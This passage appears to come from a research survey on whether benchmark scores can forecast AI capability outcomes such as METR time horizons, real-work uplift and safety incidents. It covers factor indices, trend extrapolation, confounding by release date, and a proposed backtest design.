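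A short record cannot support much more than this. With three factors, A and the drift contain 12 coefficients, and 12 quarters provide only 11 transitions to estimate them from. The previous period is also hard to define, because each row is an AI model and consecutive releases often come from different developers. A forecaster can use only the best model in each quarter, but this discards most of the rows.

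### The Rosetta Stone mapping

The closest existing case is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which compresses benchmark scores into one capability index and uses it to predict a model's time horizon. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

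Their data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores, so about a fifth of the cells are filled. They assume that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. Least squares with a small penalty on large values estimates all three. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Neither release dates nor time horizons enter this step.

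They then took the models with a published time horizon, fitted a straight line to a random 60% of them and tested it on the other 40%. The line is

log(horizon in minutes) = 3.69 C − 4.58.

| Model | Index | Horizon from the line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 3 hours |

In economic forecasting terms, this is close to PCR with one nonlinear factor. The study does not use the target to build the index, so it does not test supervised extraction. Its result can still serve as a baseline for supervised methods.

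| Predictor of log time horizon | R-squared on held-out models |
|---|---|
| Capability index | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |

The other 20 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with the time horizon data. FrontierMath had about ten, so its 0.97 is based on roughly four held-out models. Six benchmarks beat the index, but each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the index. SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had a negative R-squared, so its predictions were worse than simply predicting the mean. A fair comparison would test every predictor on the same models. The clearest advantage of the index is that it covers more models.

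An R-squared of 0.85 also leaves fairly large errors, because time horizons vary so much. If the index values that Ho and colleagues list for 17 well-known models are typical, the standard deviation of the error is a factor of about 1.75. A 95% interval would run from one third to three times the predicted horizon.

The random split makes this a test of interpolation. The training set includes models from the same months as a held-out model from early 2025, so the result does not show how well the line predicts models newer than any in the training set.

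### A trend that changes speed

Ho and colleagues also extrapolated the index. It rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) among models that were the best when released. They projected that by October 2028 the index would reach about 4.4 and the time horizon would reach 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The top of that interval is 11.5 times the bottom. Uncertainty in the slope alone produces a ratio of e^(3.69 × 0.22 × 3) = 11.4, so the interval seems to leave out errors in the mapping and any change in how fast the index rises. If the index rose twice as fast for those three years, the horizon would be about 440 times as long as projected.

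The pace of progress sometimes changes. Ho and colleagues fitted the trend to data up to September 2024, a cutoff they chose as a hard case, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when the first reasoning models appeared. When they allowed one break in the trend, the fit placed it in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their method for detecting a doubling of speed also detected one in 38% of simulations that had none, so a forecaster should be slow to adopt a new slope after a few strong releases.

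More recent evidence also suggests faster progress, but the size of the change is unclear. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on Epoch AI's version of the index had roughly doubled since October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. On the Rosetta Stone line, that is 0.63 index units a year, within the original interval.

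If the index rose at twice 0.55 units a year and the line still held, horizons would double about every two months. The two METR estimates give forecasters a reason not to assume that the line still holds, but they don't prove that it has changed, because they cover different models and perhaps different periods.

The level of the forecast has been more accurate than one might expect. Ho and colleagues' trend and line imply a horizon of about 30 to 45 hours for November 2026, depending on which of their rounded figures one starts from. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. METR had added harder tasks by then, so the agreement is only rough.

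### Why rising series seem to predict each other

Both the index and the time horizon rise with release date, and that alone can produce a high R-squared. Suppose a benchmark score and an outcome each have a correlation of 0.9 with release date and have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an R-squared of 0.66. Averaging 100 such benchmarks removes most of what is specific to each one, so the average is almost perfectly correlated with release date. It predicts the outcome with an R-squared of about 0.81, the same as release date alone.

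Adding more models does not remove this correlation, because it is real, and it is useful as long as both trends continue. But the benchmarks then add no information beyond the date, and they will mislead when a model departs from the trend or one of the trends changes speed. For example, a new small model might have the low scores of a model from two years earlier. If only the date connected scores to outcomes, those low scores would not help predict the new model's outcome.

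Release date accounts for about 82% of the variance in the Rosetta Stone index across the 17 models that Ho and colleagues list. If time horizons had a correlation of 0.9 with release date in these models, date alone would predict them with an R-squared of 0.81, and adding the index would raise it to about 0.87. The 0.9 is assumed, but the example shows how a predictor with an R-squared of 0.85 could improve only a little on date.

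Supervised methods are especially prone to this problem. PLS gives weight to every benchmark that rises along with the target, so its first component mostly measures the date. As with general capability, the remedy is to regress the date out of the target and the indicators before fitting PLS, using only the training rows. The forecast is then the trend plus the deviation from it predicted from the scores.

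### Time horizons as targets

Time horizons are the most promising target for such tests, because they exist for a few dozen models and have interpretable units. They are estimates, though, and METR's choices affect them. The usual method fits the equation

log odds of success = a_j − b log₂(human time)

to model j's results on many tasks. The time horizon is the human time at which the log odds are zero, so log₂(horizon) = a_j / b. In METR's original version, each AI model has its own b.

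Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to log time with a flexible curve and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises almost linearly with log time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

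Their curve predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. Because they held out tasks rather than AI models, this is evidence that the curve improves estimates of existing models' horizons, but not that it improves forecasts of later models' horizons.

The model's abilities a_j match METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R-squared = 0.996), which may be the more important result for factor methods. The published log horizon is thus nearly a one-factor ability score for software tasks. Unsurprisingly, a one-factor index of other benchmarks predicts it well, and a method designed to find minor factors has little room to improve on that index.

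A forecaster could predict the ability and convert it to a time horizon only at the end. Where the curve is flat, a small error in ability becomes a large error in the horizon. Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take people about 30 hours.

Estimates for the strongest models are also very noisy. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and going from the lower end to the upper would take 13 months at the recent pace of progress. Cotra notes that the data had only 19 tasks longer than 8 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours on a harder set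 of tasks, which is close to the January forecast.

Errors that affect all models equally do less damage. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The constant in the Rosetta Stone line would absorb such an error. Revisions that affect some models more than others do more damage because they can also change the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that did this, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A backtest should therefore use one version of the data throughout.

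### Horizons without new human timings

Human timings are expensive, and Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to do without new ones. They estimate each task's difficulty from which AI models solve it, using

log odds of success = a_i (θ_j − b_i),

where θ_j is the ability of model j, b_i is the difficulty of task i and a_i is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They then relate difficulty to log human time on METR's 170 timed tasks. The R-squared is 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26.

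Their theoretical argument for a straight line is weak. They infer that ability and log horizon are proportional because both rise linearly with time, but the same reasoning would connect any two quantities with steady trends. The regression is better evidence because it compares tasks, and a shared trend in release dates cannot explain why tasks that take people longer are harder for AI models.

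The line also transferred to some new tasks. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the recorded ones. However, the R-squared was only 0.45, and the analysis left out challenges that no model solved. After Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of the results at random, the models' estimated abilities still had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original estimates.

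They estimate that the horizon doubles about every six months. Their method could give a forecaster horizons for many more models, but the horizons come from the models' own benchmark results. Predicting them from scores on the same benchmarks would be circular, since errors in the scores would also appear in the target.

### Outcomes in real work

There are far fewer measurements of outcomes that people care about more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned AI models. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment is informative about those two models, but two models are too few to determine which of 133 benchmarks predict the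 speed-up.

Other measurements cover a single developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not easily build a comparable measure for other companies. Even time horizons have gaps, because METR's limited capacity can delay measurements or lead it to skip a release, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes.

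Some outcomes vary too little to be forecast. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. If every model scores zero, a regression has no differences to explain until some models begin to succeed.

Benchmark-based horizons may also be poor guides to the length of real tasks that models can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the slope of the line would need correcting as well as the constant, and that takes outcomes from several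 generations of models. A constant ratio would be easy to correct because it would change only the constant.

### Safety outcomes

Whether safety scores help to forecast safety outcomes is a separate question from whether they correlate with capability. *Safetywashing* proposed the correlation as a warning sign in 2024. But a safety score can correlate strongly with capability and still add information, or be unrelated to capability and add none. If r_sc is the correlation between the safety score and capability, and r_ys and r_yc are the outcome's correlations with each, then adding the safety score to a regression on capability raises R-squared by

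(r_ys − r_yc r_sc)² / (1 − r_sc²).

The table assumes that capability has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome.

| Safety score's correlation with capability | Its correlation with the outcome | Added R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The first case is possible but probably rare. Only 19% of that safety score's variance is independent of capability, and measurement noise could easily account for most of that 19%.

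Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found separate safety factors, which gives some reason to expect that evaluation scores contain information beyond capability. But their study, like the one by Desai and colleagues, compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so it does not show that any of these factors predicts what models do in use.

To test that, researchers would need an outcome that is defined the same way for every model and measured independently of the benchmarks. They would also need nearly 50 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting an added R-squared of 0.12 in the example above, at the usual 5% significance level. None of these studies of safety benchmarks measured such an outcome for any model.

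Serious failures are also rare, which makes their rates noisy. Ten incidents in 100,000 sessions give a rate with a relative standard error of 32%. The rate also depends on who uses the model and which safeguards surround it. Developers try to fix the failures they find, so a score that predicted failures in one generation of models may not predict them in the next. A controlled test, such as counting unauthorized actions in the same simulated office for 50 models, would avoid some of these problems, but it would still be an evaluation, and someone would have to check that it resembles real use.

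### A test by release date

A direct test would go through the models in order of release and forecast each one's outcome from earlier models only. With the 26 models in Nguyen and Fithian's data, a forecaster could fit every method to the first 12 and forecast the other 14 one at a time, refitting before each forecast. The training data should contain only scores and outcomes published before the target model's release, because developers and evaluators often add results for old models later. As in cross-validation, every preparatory step must use only the training data.

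Each method in the comparison would answer a different question.

| Method | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Release date alone | How much the trend predicts without any scores |
| One-factor index | Whether general capability improves on the date |
| PCR or matrix completion, then regression | Whether further unsupervised factors help |
| Ridge regression | Whether factors are needed at all |
| PLS | Whether using the target to build factors helps |
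| PPLS | Whether a likelihood and exact treatment of missing scores help |
| Robust PPLS | Whether giving suspicious scores less weight helps |

All methods except the first should also include the release date, so that none performs worse merely because it lacks a trend. Ridge and PLS need a complete table, so they should receive the same filled-in scores, computed from the training data. Running PPLS a second time on that table would separate the benefit of its likelihood from that of its missing-data formulas.

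The comparison should have two versions. In the first, the forecaster sees the new model's benchmark scores but not its outcome. In the second, the forecaster knows only the model's planned release date and has to forecast its factors as well as its outcome. Ridge and PLS can be used in the second version only if another method forecasts their indicators, so simple trend extrapolation may be very hard to beat.

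For time horizons, it makes sense to measure errors in doublings. A forecast of 4 hours for a model with a horizon of 8 hours is wrong by one doubling, and so is a forecast of 16. The intervals need checking as well. Coverage alone rewards very wide intervals, so a better measure for an 80% interval is

width + 10 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval),

averaged over the forecasts, where lower is better. The factor of 10 is 2 divided by the 20% of outcomes that should fall outside.

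Fourteen forecasts would be enough to detect only large differences. The measured coverage of a correctly calibrated 80% interval would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. If the difference between two methods' absolute errors varies across models with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the average difference has a standard error of 0.13 doublings. An advantage of less than about a quarter of a doubling would then look like noise, and related models would make the real uncertainty larger.

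A placebo test would help detect results driven by a time trend. The forecaster would replace each benchmark with an artificial series that has the same missing cells and the same relationship to release date, but otherwise random values. If PLS or PPLS forecasts as well from these series as from the real scores, the scores add nothing to the forecast beyond the release date.

Published log horizons are nearly a one-factor ability score, so the one-factor index would probably be hard to beat at predicting them. A tie on that target would be little evidence about how the methods compare on outcomes that depend on a minor factor. The same comparison should therefore also be made on a target such as success at real tasks inside companies or the rate of unauthorized actions, once someone has measured it for enough models.
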